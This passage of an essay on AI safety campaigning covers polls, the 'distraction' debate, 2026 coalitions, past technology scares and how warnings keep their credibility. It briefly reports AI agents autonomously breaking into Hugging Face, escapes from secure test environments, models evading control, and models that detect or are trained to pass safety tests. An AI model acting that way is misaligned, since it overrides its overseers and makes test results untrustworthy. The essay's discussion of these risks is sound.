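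Some opponents of the AI companies also believe conspiracy theories. Benjamin Dow, who studies such beliefs, gives the example in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* of people who think the companies are building AI to destroy jobs so that citizens will depend on government payments. Dow points out that companies sometimes conceal information and act in secret, so suspicion of them can be reasonable. It becomes a problem when people accept no explanation except a secret plot and treat any evidence against it as part of the plot.

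### Do the companies mean it?

Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. In the *Politico* poll, 26% thought that leaders who warned about AI killing humanity were doing so as marketing, while about half thought they meant it. Some people also suspect that large companies want rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

Companies have used fear to compete before. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to convince Americans that his rival's alternating current was deadly. But Edison was warning about someone else's product, whereas Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman are warning about their own. Trump made a similar point by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant it as a criticism, but they may believe the danger is real, or they may expect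 the rules to cost them less than he thinks.

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when acting on it would hurt the speaker's interests. A company risks little by saying in general terms that AI is dangerous, and doing so may attract investors. It would risk more by supporting a binding limit on its own most advanced models. The employees who asked the government to help slow progress could lose money if it agreed. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", which is hard to explain as a sales technique. Still, outsiders can fairly ask why the companies keep building the systems they warn about.

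Even a selfish motive would not show that a warning was false. Andrew Wakefield's hidden payments were a good reason to examine his claims about the MMR vaccine, but refuting those claims took large studies. No such studies exist for AI catastrophe, so people have to rely more on their opinion of the speaker. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

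## AI safety and AI ethics campaigners: competing concerns and shared campaigns

Years before 2026, AI ethics campaigners suspected that talk of AI catastrophe helped the AI companies. They also complained that it drew attention and concern away from the harms AI was already causing people, a claim researchers call the distraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, AI safety campaigners succeed at the expense of AI ethics campaigners, and the alliances the two groups formed in 2026 are hard to justify.

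### The argument of 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days later, four of that paper's authors criticised the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), writing that it was dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They listed harms that the letter did not address: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, AI-generated media spreading, and a few people gaining too much power. But they agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on AI-generated media.

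Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The journal *Nature* soon published an editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for us to safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that doing so takes nothing away from other work.

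Legislators have also made this argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes how a British House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But the committee accepted that it could not rule out a catastrophe.

### Three experiments with headlines

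In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people worry less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

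Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI threatening humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not style. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's average ratings, compared with the control group.

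| Belief | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI could cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years | 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

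An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In every group of the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The third experiment, which was larger, found a small rise. The headlines may still slightly reduce how serious people think present harms would be, but a large reduction is unlikely.

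People answered immediately after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show the effects of months of news coverage. Nor can they show effects on news agendas or legislation, where the distraction hypothesis is more plausible. A reader can become more worried about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a committee has to divide limited time between them. Testing this would require counting articles, hearings and laws over several years and estimating what would have filled the time otherwise.

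State laws give some reason to doubt that warnings of catastrophe crowded out all other concerns about AI. In a letter described by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025), 36 attorneys general from both parties pointed out that US states had already passed laws against AI harms such as scams and deepfakes. States therefore kept legislating on present harms through more than two years of prominent warnings about extinction, though nobody knows whether they would have done more without those warnings.

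### What critics said AI could not do

Some AI ethics campaigners also argued that the dangerous systems were imaginary. Gebru and colleagues used that word for machines with "human-competitive intelligence", and Fortune (2023) reported Emily Bender's complaint that the pause letter fed the hype around AI. The claim that these systems were imaginary is easier to check than the distraction hypothesis, because it can be tested against more than three years of later AI systems.

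Bender, a computational linguist, had made a more specific claim in 2020. After GPT-2 gave useless answers to the prompt "Three plus five equals", she and Alexander Koller argued that even this problem was beyond any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that same year, was trained only to predict text and could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. AI has since reached the winning standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face, acting autonomously according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. "Human-competitive" is now a fair description of AI at mathematics and some kinds of hacking, though this does not show that superintelligence is near.

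Bender's main argument, which she makes in the lecture *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023), is that language models handle the form of language without understanding its meaning. She may be right, depending on how we define understanding. But we can infer little from this about how much damage AI could do, since a computer virus can shut down a hospital without understanding anything.

The criticisms of present harms have held up much better. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Gebru and colleagues also warned that describing chatbots as if they had minds would lead people to trust them uncritically, and several families have since blamed chatbots for their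 children's suicides.

These criticisms can all be true even if AI is capable. More capable systems make deepfakes more convincing and give employers more reason to replace workers. A campaigner who says in one speech that AI exploits workers and that it is only a parrot is therefore combining a strong claim with a weak one. Listeners who have watched AI do difficult work may then discount both, although no study seems to have tested this.

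### Leading with jobs and children

Some AI safety campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should start with harms people can picture in their own lives. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to raise public concern about AI.

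Their best evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans from October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Forcing a choice prevents people from calling every message important.

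Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality, mental health and existential risk were at the bottom. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The test only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked one may have persuaded some people. Three messages are too few to represent a theme, and one odd sentence about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers measured what people said would move them. In their focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action, which suggests caution about the winning theme. The survey also came almost a year before the warnings of September 2026, after which national polls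 found widespread concern about human survival.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these psychological mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI. Their data on internet searches are more suggestive. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the first international summit on AI safety, then jumped in August 2025 when journalists reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

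Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of real harm to raise AI's political importance, "regardless of how common they may be". This advice could damage credibility. They also say that a story about such a death leads people to think these deaths are more common than they may be, because a vivid example comes easily to mind. Kuran and Sunstein described the same process in availability cascades. A campaign that used it could cause excess fear of chatbots even if every story was true.

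The strategy also works only if concern about everyday harms leads to rules that reduce catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicides linked to chatbots, which could lead legislators to require safety tests before release and independent audits, and to impose legal liability. Regulators could later apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite environmental policy as a precedent, because worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into it. They accept that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, and that companies might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

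### The GM protests as a model

In 2023 a researcher who had joined AI protests studied the European campaign against GM food to see what AI protesters could learn from it. The researcher concluded that reasoned arguments about future risks rarely mobilise people, and that successful movements usually describe an injustice and name someone responsible for it. GM protesters called Monsanto "Monsatan", while AI protesters used slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" and tended to blame an arms race or human nature. The researcher advised AI protesters to blame the technology companies, especially executives who warn of extinction while building the systems they warn about.

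The historical part of the study draws on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. The researcher was less confident about the lessons for AI, which came from a much shorter review of research on social movements. The two cases also differ in important ways. GM campaigners could threaten supermarkets with a boycott, but AI companies were already spending far more than they earned, so losing customers threatened them less. GM campaigners had no allies inside Monsanto, whereas AI safety campaigners rely on researchers at the AI companies, whom hostile protests could alienate.

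The study examined how protests succeed and deliberately did not assess whether the protesters were right. The GM campaign is a good model by that standard because it helped win a moratorium, but some of its members spread claims about tumours that better experiments did not support, which makes it a poor model for keeping later warnings credible. Campaigners can follow the advice on injustice without repeating that mistake. The complaint that a few executives are deciding what risks everyone must take is about consent, and remains reasonable whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

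The researcher expected AI protesters to find allies among artists but doubted that AI ethics groups would join them. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, had called concern about existential risk "corporate-funded junk science". The researcher also found that the protesters' main weakness was a lack of political allies. Three years later, both this lack and the division between protesters and ethics groups looked like smaller obstacles.

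### The coalitions of 2026

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter, gathered conservatives, progressives, trade unionists and religious leaders in New Orleans to agree on a shared statement. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) sets out 33 principles. One would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Others deal with present harms, such as chatbots that exploit children, misuse of personal data and companies that escape liability.

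The signatories probably agree on little else. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists among them Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump in his first term, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, also signed. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign in five states.

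Hardin also reports that 83% of people polled agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". That figure is unsurprising, since few people would argue for the opposite. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) explains that 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. This format shows which statement people prefer, but not what they would give up for it.

The institute has also supported campaigns that other groups began. It signed a letter on workers' rights and discrimination after the organisers had sent it to Congress (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). In May it signed a letter from The Tech Oversight Project (2026) alongside Greenpeace USA, a teachers' union and child-safety groups. The letter opposed federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws on AI. Opponents of state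 regulation have formed coalitions too. In R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), one coalition asks Congress for a temporary version of such a law.

On 15 September Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that they agreed that stronger safeguards were needed but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, and Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

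These coalitions have brought AI safety campaigners closer to unions, child-safety groups and consumer advocates, but have not clearly won over the people who made the distraction argument in 2023. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows the logos of 42 organisations, but not those of the Algorithmic Justice League or DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded.

### What an alliance can cost

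Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes building a mass movement. He thinks AI safety campaigners' main strengths are the credibility of their experts and broad but vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that he fears reasonable groups would become associated with people who seem like cranks. Some organisations evidently share this fear. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks, when clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted his words.

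Allies may also repeat each other's weak claims. Ekō, a campaign group that signed the declaration, runs a petition for it, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), where it adds that AI is "increasing our energy and healthcare bills". Neither claim is in the declaration, and Ekō gives no figure for either. The signatories demand in the declaration that companies describe their systems honestly, but they make no such promise about their own campaigns.

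Ekō's petition is evidence that weak claims enter a shared campaign, but it doesn't show that they made anyone trust the Future of Life Institute less. The only support for that is by analogy, mainly with the GM campaign, in which doubtful rat studies became associated with opponents who had other objections. Transformer quotes Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, who expects disagreements over claims about data centres' water use to cause trouble in any broad alliance.

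A partisan label could do more lasting damage, because people may then judge the danger by which party talks about it. In Kahan's HPV vaccine experiment, the division disappeared once experts took unexpected sides, which suggests that having Bannon and Sanders on the same stage could help. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI campaigners.

Some members of the alliance are already using partisan arguments. In April 2026, 14 groups, some of them concerned with AI safety, used The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) to urge Democrats in Congress to reject support from Leading the Future, a "Trump-backed" political fund. This may work on Democrats, but it also presents AI regulation to Republican voters as a Democratic cause. In a September poll, Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. The alliance probably did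 not cause that difference, since the poll came just after Trump had called the danger a hoax.

People may also feel deceived if campaigners use a present harm as a pretext for a different fear. Sherman told Transformer that his main concern is extinction and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The Center for AI Safety asks visitors to its Team Human campaign page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, about scams, deepfakes and children, and then invites them to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown in AI. A slowdown would do little about scams that criminals can carry out with existing systems.

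There is good evidence that some campaigners think this way, but no evidence that the public resents it. The nearest precedent is the backlash against Merck's lobbying for its HPV vaccine. But Merck had hidden its role, while the Team Human page shows the statement openly and Sherman described his strategy to a reporter. The conflict is more likely to appear if the allies win something. Parents might see an age limit on chatbots as a victory, while AI safety campaigners would see it as the shallow result that Trippenbach and colleagues warn about.

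### Why campaigners seek allies anyway

Supporters of a broad movement reply that careful experts have already tried working alone. AI safety specialists helped shape President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the EU's AI Act and the British government's AI Security Institute. But Trump revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Transformer calls these successes fragile. The experts had persuaded officials, but few voters noticed when later politicians undid their work.

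Industry money makes the problem worse. Leading the Future, funded by technology investors and executives, says it has raised $140 million to support pro-industry candidates. By comparison, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the campaign group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whichever groups have organised.

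The broad approach has produced some results. Early in September, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders was already a critic of the technology companies, though, so the coalition may deserve little of the credit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, writes that it is far from settled whether such alliances will change policy, and mentions a discouraging precedent: in June Alex Bores, a New York legislator, lost a closely watched congressional primary that had centred on AI safety.

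## What the cases share, and what AI advocates could do

The coalitions of 2026 are too new to show whether their methods will keep later warnings credible, so the table compares the two AI cases with older ones. It includes cases where campaigners raised an alarm and cases where officials gave a reassurance, since either can mislead the public.

| Case | Main claim | Evidence at the time | Trigger event | Prior trust in officials | Benefit users could see | Party label | How long the belief lasted | How long the policy lasted |
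|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food, Europe | It is unsafe to eat | Weak | Unlabelled soya, 1996 | Probably lower in Britain after the beef affair | Little | Some, through Green parties | Decades, though probably weaker since 2010 | No approvals until 2004; strict rules eased in part in 2026 |
| Nuclear power, US and Germany | Reactors are too dangerous | Mixed: real accidents, some inflated death tolls | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Low in the US after the AEC's record | Little: power is the same from any source | Strong in Germany | Decades, with recoveries | German owners are dismantling the reactors |
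| MMR vaccine, Britain | It causes autism | Very weak, partly fraudulent | Wakefield's press conference, 1998 | Probably lower after the beef affair | Little while measles was rare | None | Under ten years for most doubters | No restriction |
| HPV vaccine, US | It is risky, and schools should not require it | Weak on the risk | Merck's lobbying, 2006–07 | No clear measure | Little: it prevents cancer decades later | Strong | Several years at least | Most states never required it |
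| Beef, Britain | It is safe | Too thin for certainty | Announcement of March 1996 | No clear measure | Yes | Weak | About six years | Export ban, 1996–2006 |
| Dengvaxia, Philippines | It is killing many children | Weak | Sanofi's announcement, 2017 | High for vaccines | Little | Strong | Vaccine confidence still down in 2022 | Programme stopped in 2017 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, US | Vaccinated people do not catch or spread the virus | Partly right, but overstated | Delta outbreaks, 2021 | High for scientists | Yes | Strong | Months | Federal mandates ended in 2023 |
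| Ozone layer | CFCs are destroying it | Good, and later very good | Ozone hole, 1985 | No clear measure | Yes, but substitutes existed | Weak | Still current, and correct | Treaty since 1987 |
| Year-2000 bug | Computers will fail | Good for critical systems, weak for general collapse | New year 2000 | No clear measure | Little: successful repairs were invisible | None | Ended overnight; many now call the bug a myth | Ended in 2000 |
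| AI water use | A chatbot uses a bottle of water per email | Weak | *Washington Post* article, 2024 | Low for AI companies | Yes | Weak | Two years so far | Local moratoria, one for five years |
| AI catastrophe | AI could kill or disempower everyone | Specialists disagree | Warnings of September 2026 | Low for AI companies | Yes | Growing | Too early to say | Too early to say |

Some of these entries are rough. The duration for GM food comes from polls, but for the HPV vaccine it comes mostly from uptake, which also depends on cost and convenience.

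### Why some errors lasted

Most of the lasting errors involve a false claim that is easy to repeat. Examples are the claims that GM food causes tumours, that MMR causes autism, that Dengvaxia was killing large numbers of children and that consultants invented the year-2000 bug. But the claims that beef was safe and that vaccinated people did not get COVID-19 were just as easy to repeat, and neither belief lasted.

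The difference may be whether events could contradict the claim in public. Young people died of a new brain disease, and vaccinated people saw their vaccinated friends fall ill. No comparable event can show a shopper that GM maize did them no harm. False fears may tend to last longer than false reassurances, because the news covers harm but not its absence. The HPV vaccine doesn't fit this explanation well, since American uptake was slow for years even though no false claim about it was as famous as Wakefield's. The ozone warning shows that true claims can also be easy to repeat.

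Earlier overclaiming by officials helps explain how scares begin, but not how long they last. Britain had the worst experience of false assurances about beef, yet doubts about MMR and GM food eased there within several years. In Bulgaria, GM ingredients were still the most common food worry in 2025. The American HPV dispute grew out of a company's lobbying, with no earlier official falsehood, and the year-2000 myth followed official warnings rather than reassurance.

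The lack of a visible benefit fits more of the cases. Shoppers saw no benefit from unlabelled GM soya, and parents rarely see the disease that a vaccine has prevented. Europeans who rejected GM food accepted biotechnology in medicine, and American support for nuclear power rose when energy was expensive. However, a visible benefit may lead people to accept a risk without changing how large they think it is. COVID-19 vaccines also fit badly, because confidence in scientists fell even though the vaccines saved many lives.

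Mistaken beliefs can last even when an issue isn't partisan. In the Pew surveys, the gap between scientists and the public was widest on GM food, although Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on it. But partisanship may revive an old mistaken belief or keep it from fading. The share of Republicans who called childhood vaccination extremely important fell by half between 2019 and 2024, two decades after Wakefield's paper.

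When a law based on a mistaken belief outlasts public support, it mainly prolongs the harm. By the time most Germans thought it was wrong to give up nuclear power, the last reactors were about to close. The belief that vaccines cause autism, by contrast, survived for decades without a law behind it. But durable laws are valuable when the warning was right, as the ozone treaty shows.

### The controversies nobody remembers

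These comparisons all rely on famous controversies, which people study because something went wrong. Suppose 100 technologies attract a false claim that is easy to repeat, and the public ends up with a lasting mistaken belief about five of them. Someone who studies only those five will find such a claim every time and may call it the cause, even though the other 95 attracted such claims without the same result. The hepatitis B vaccine had several features that might have predicted controversy, but for years there was hardly any.

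People looking for a model to copy tend to choose campaigns that won, which is a problem. *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI protesters could learn from the GM protests, examined a campaign that had achieved a moratorium. One reader suggested counting how many protest movements look right in hindsight, and thought that opponents of fossil fuels did but opponents of GM food and nuclear power did not. The study's author asked which movements should be counted. Because many AI researchers are protesting, the author thought a closer comparison might be the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by scientists from the atomic bomb project.

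### How AI differs

A campaigner who wanted to be accurate about MMR or GM food could find out what most specialists had concluded. AI advocates can't do the same for AI catastrophe, because specialists disagree so widely about it.

The evidence about AI also changes within months, whereas research on GM food kept reaching similar conclusions over twenty years. The energy used by a typical Google prompt fell so fast in a single year that an accurate figure could be badly out of date by the time a campaign published it. Reassurances can become outdated just as quickly, as the escapes from secure test environments in 2026 showed.

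In 2023, *Go Mobilize* put the share of the public using AI every day at over a quarter. If visible benefits make fear less durable, exaggerated fear of AI should fade faster than fear of GM food did. But surveys conflict on whether people who use AI more worry less. A YouGov poll that *Go Mobilize* cites found that more frequent users were more concerned about AI, while the 2026 Chapman survey found that heavy users worried less. Everyday use is also a poor guide to the largest risks, since getting good recipes from a chatbot gives a user little evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

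The most important difference is that nobody would be left to learn from the worst outcome. The public discovered its mistake about beef after people had died, and Britain then changed its rules. People who wait for similar proof about extinction will never be able to use it. This is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, but campaigners may also think it justifies any exaggeration. If a warning comes years too early, campaigners will still need people to believe the next one.

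### Giving probabilities and dates

Experiments on official statistics suggest that giving a numerical range reduces trust only a little, while a vague caveat reduces it more. AI warnings are forecasts, though, and people might judge uncertainty about the future differently. Kerr and colleagues tested this with 2,309 people in Britain, who read figures for either current or predicted COVID-19 deaths. Ranges had little effect on trust in both cases. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range did not make the number seem noticeably more uncertain. An honest, wide range may therefore reduce trust no more than a narrow one, but readers may not notice how wide it is.

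Ranges may even be more persuasive. In 12 studies with 17,615 people, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) compared numerical advice with and without a confidence interval. In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the advice that included the range, although some of the differences could have been due to chance. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* describes a two-stage experiment on COVID-19 vaccines with 2,165 people. It concludes that admitting uncertainty can do some harm at first but more good in the long term, because people who have been told that results may disappoint react less strongly when they do.

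None of these experiments concerned human extinction, and some people react badly to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews an older study in which about a third of participants thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. In small focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust. Journalists can also garble odds that come with conditions, as Christiano's several estimates show.

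Words can also mislead. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* reports an experiment in which experts were more likely to choose words over numbers when they wanted to persuade an audience that a policy worked. Words let them suggest a larger effect without saying anything false, so policymakers could end up overestimating what the policy does. The study recommends giving both words and numbers. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that climate scientists have suffered because people took their imprecise forecasts to be more confident than the scientists intended.

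Predicting a date is riskier than giving a probability, because people notice when the date passes. The AI safety supporter who checked past warnings for failed predictions tentatively recommends making fewer and less specific forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive, while still planning for an early arrival. That would give critics less to quote, but campaigners who never commit to a forecast also get no credit for being right. A reasonable compromise is to predict dates for earlier steps, such as AI becoming able to do a particular kind of research unaided, and to give only a broad range of dates for the catastrophe.

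### Whether careful language moves politicians

Some campaigners think they have to avoid hedging. One, who puts the chance of doom from superintelligence at about 90%, argues that careful language rarely produces urgent political action. In this campaigner's experience, many people who hear of a 10% chance of extinction think of it as "only" 10% and accept the risk. The campaigner also thinks that overconfidence loses credibility mainly with technical specialists, and that they matter less than voters and officials. The beef affair counts against the idea that mainly specialists are put off, since ministers who had sounded too confident lost the trust of ordinary shoppers.

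Nate Soares makes a more careful case for bluntness in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have made AI companies file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction, but they did not. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that an even milder version might have passed, while Soares concluded that the mildness was the problem. Politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz were treating AI rules as a burden on an ordinary industry competing with China, and a request for annual reports gave them no reason to think otherwise. Soares concedes that he and the drafter each took the defeat as support for what they already believed.

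Soares has somewhat better evidence from the reception of his own book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time he wrote, no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public. Some people will evidently listen to blunt warnings, but this doesn't show that such warnings win votes.

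Bluntness and honest probabilities are also compatible. In its essay, MIRI asks people to say what they believe, and defines cowardice by what they leave out rather than by their tone. A campaigner who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% can meet that standard without claiming near certainty. They can state the number plainly and add that no other industry could impose such a risk.

### Separating present harms, future harms and policies

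A campaigner can cite a death linked to a chatbot when arguing to parents for age limits or legal liability, and can present loss of control as a separate danger with its own evidence. Keeping the two apart matters because, in the GM campaign, opponents who mixed tumour claims with objections to seed patents let critics dismiss both. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments also suggest that campaigners can discuss the future danger without reducing concern about present ones.

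Advocates need to separate facts from policies in the same way. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues that mixing them may work for a while, because people who accept the facts may accept the policy too, but that people who dislike the policy later start to reject the facts. The climate experiment that Kahan describes supports this, since people became more divided over a piece of evidence when they had first read about cutting emissions.

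Campaigners who keep extinction separate from present grievances may draw smaller crowds, because extinction came last when Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which messages would make them act. But using a present grievance as a stand-in can also misdirect the public's energy. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) welcomes local opposition as a starting point but warns that it can hide the companies' larger aim of capturing the value that whole industries now create.

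Masley corrects claims about AI's water use, but he also worries about advanced AI. He fears that voters will see a ban on data centres as the toughest position on AI and lose interest in rules for the models themselves. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked sites elsewhere. He accepts that a national moratorium combined with strict export controls could be different.

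### Saying what would lower concern

Scientists who warned about ozone loss sharply lowered their forecast as their models changed, but governments still acted when measurements in Antarctica were much worse than forecast. Forecasters of the year-2000 bug could also have lowered theirs in mid-1999, when critical systems had survived the first date changes, but the more dramatic predictions kept circulating.

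AI safety campaigners could say in advance what would change their minds. For example, they could say they would lower their estimates of the risk if several generations of more capable models stopped trying to evade control, even when they had real opportunities to, and outside researchers could explain why. AI ethics campaigners could name the peak water demand below which they would drop their objection to a data center site.

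Opponents could use this against campaigners. A company could train a model to pass the agreed test without making it safer, then quote the campaigners' own words. Good behaviour is also ambiguous evidence if a model can detect when people are testing it. Campaigners would have to revise their conditions as they learned more, and critics would accuse them of unfairly changing the standard. Nobody seems to have tested whether naming such conditions makes a warning about AI more credible.

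### Keeping score

*How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that society should judge people who warn of danger by a detailed record of their predictions, because denouncing them whenever a danger fails to appear would silence useful warnings. The Brier score is a common way to keep such a record. Each prediction scores the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower average score is better. Someone who gave a 90% chance to a disaster that never came scores 0.9² = 0.81, while someone who said 5% scores 0.05² = 0.0025. If the disaster had happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.9025.

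The method penalizes overconfidence but is poor at judging warnings of rare events. If the true chance of a disaster is 5%, a forecaster who says 0.5% will usually score slightly better than one who says 5%, because the disaster probably won't happen. A useful record would therefore include many predictions about nearer events, such as when AI will reach a particular test score or how often agents will disobey instructions. It should also record each prediction's conditions, because a prediction of disaster "if nobody acts" shouldn't count as a failure when somebody did act.

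Campaigners may also choose which predictions to count, and being right about a technology doesn't show that their policies work. *The AI people have been right a lot* informally claims credit for a good record. One reader replied that there was no clear evidence that AI safety campaigners had improved the course of AI, and that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier.

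A good record may not attract much attention either. A reader of *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* was surprised that people with strong records on Polymarket, a betting site, had not gained more influence. Records may be most useful to officials and journalists deciding whom to consult.

### Correcting allies

Correcting a popular claim in public seems to harm a movement less than campaigners might fear. Opposition to data centres kept growing after Hao corrected *Empire of AI*. Masley argues that AI safety campaigners have a particular reason to reject bad statistics about water, because their own claims already sound extreme and listeners will assume that both come from the same hostility to AI. He had been worrying about AI since 2016, but at a discussion of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long funded work on AI safety,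 he heard a panellist ask whether it was "just hopping on the AI bandwagon". Masley also expects false claims to attract supporters who don't want anyone to question those claims.

Allies sometimes defend an inaccurate figure as "directionally correct". Masley, in *A history of the data center panic*, discusses an early estimate, about 90 times too high, of the emissions from training an AI model. People who believed the estimate at the time were wrong, and they had no way of knowing that it would later look more reasonable because newer models used huge amounts of energy. Masley adds that a model's total energy use means little unless we know how many people use it.

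Public correction can look like disloyalty, particularly from someone who disagrees about the goal. Masley thinks communities that knew all the costs and benefits would usually accept data centres, so opponents have reason to see him as an adversary. A reader who admired his honesty still found it hard to argue that public debate rewards it. Campaigners who correct a weak claim will probably do better if they offer a stronger one in its place. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* says that a single data centre can use as much water as a city of 50,000 people. A town can check that figure against the plans for its own site, which it can't do with a claim about emails.

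### Pointing to independent tests

Independent measurements settled more of the earlier disputes than better arguments did. British scientists measured the ozone hole, Danish registers showed no increase in autism after MMR, and an EU-funded team repeated Séralini's experiment with far more rats. AI campaigners could cite tests by people who gain nothing from the result, and publish the method along with the finding. The source matters because whoever does the measuring decides what to count. When Google reported that a prompt uses five drops of water, it chose to leave out the water used by power stations.

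Independent tests are slow and need access that companies control. The large Danish MMR study appeared 21 years after Wakefield's paper, and AI models go out of date much sooner. Tests also find dangers more easily than they rule them out. Campaigners who quote only the alarming results would repeat what GM opponents did with small feeding studies.

### Lessons from environmentalism and Three Mile Island

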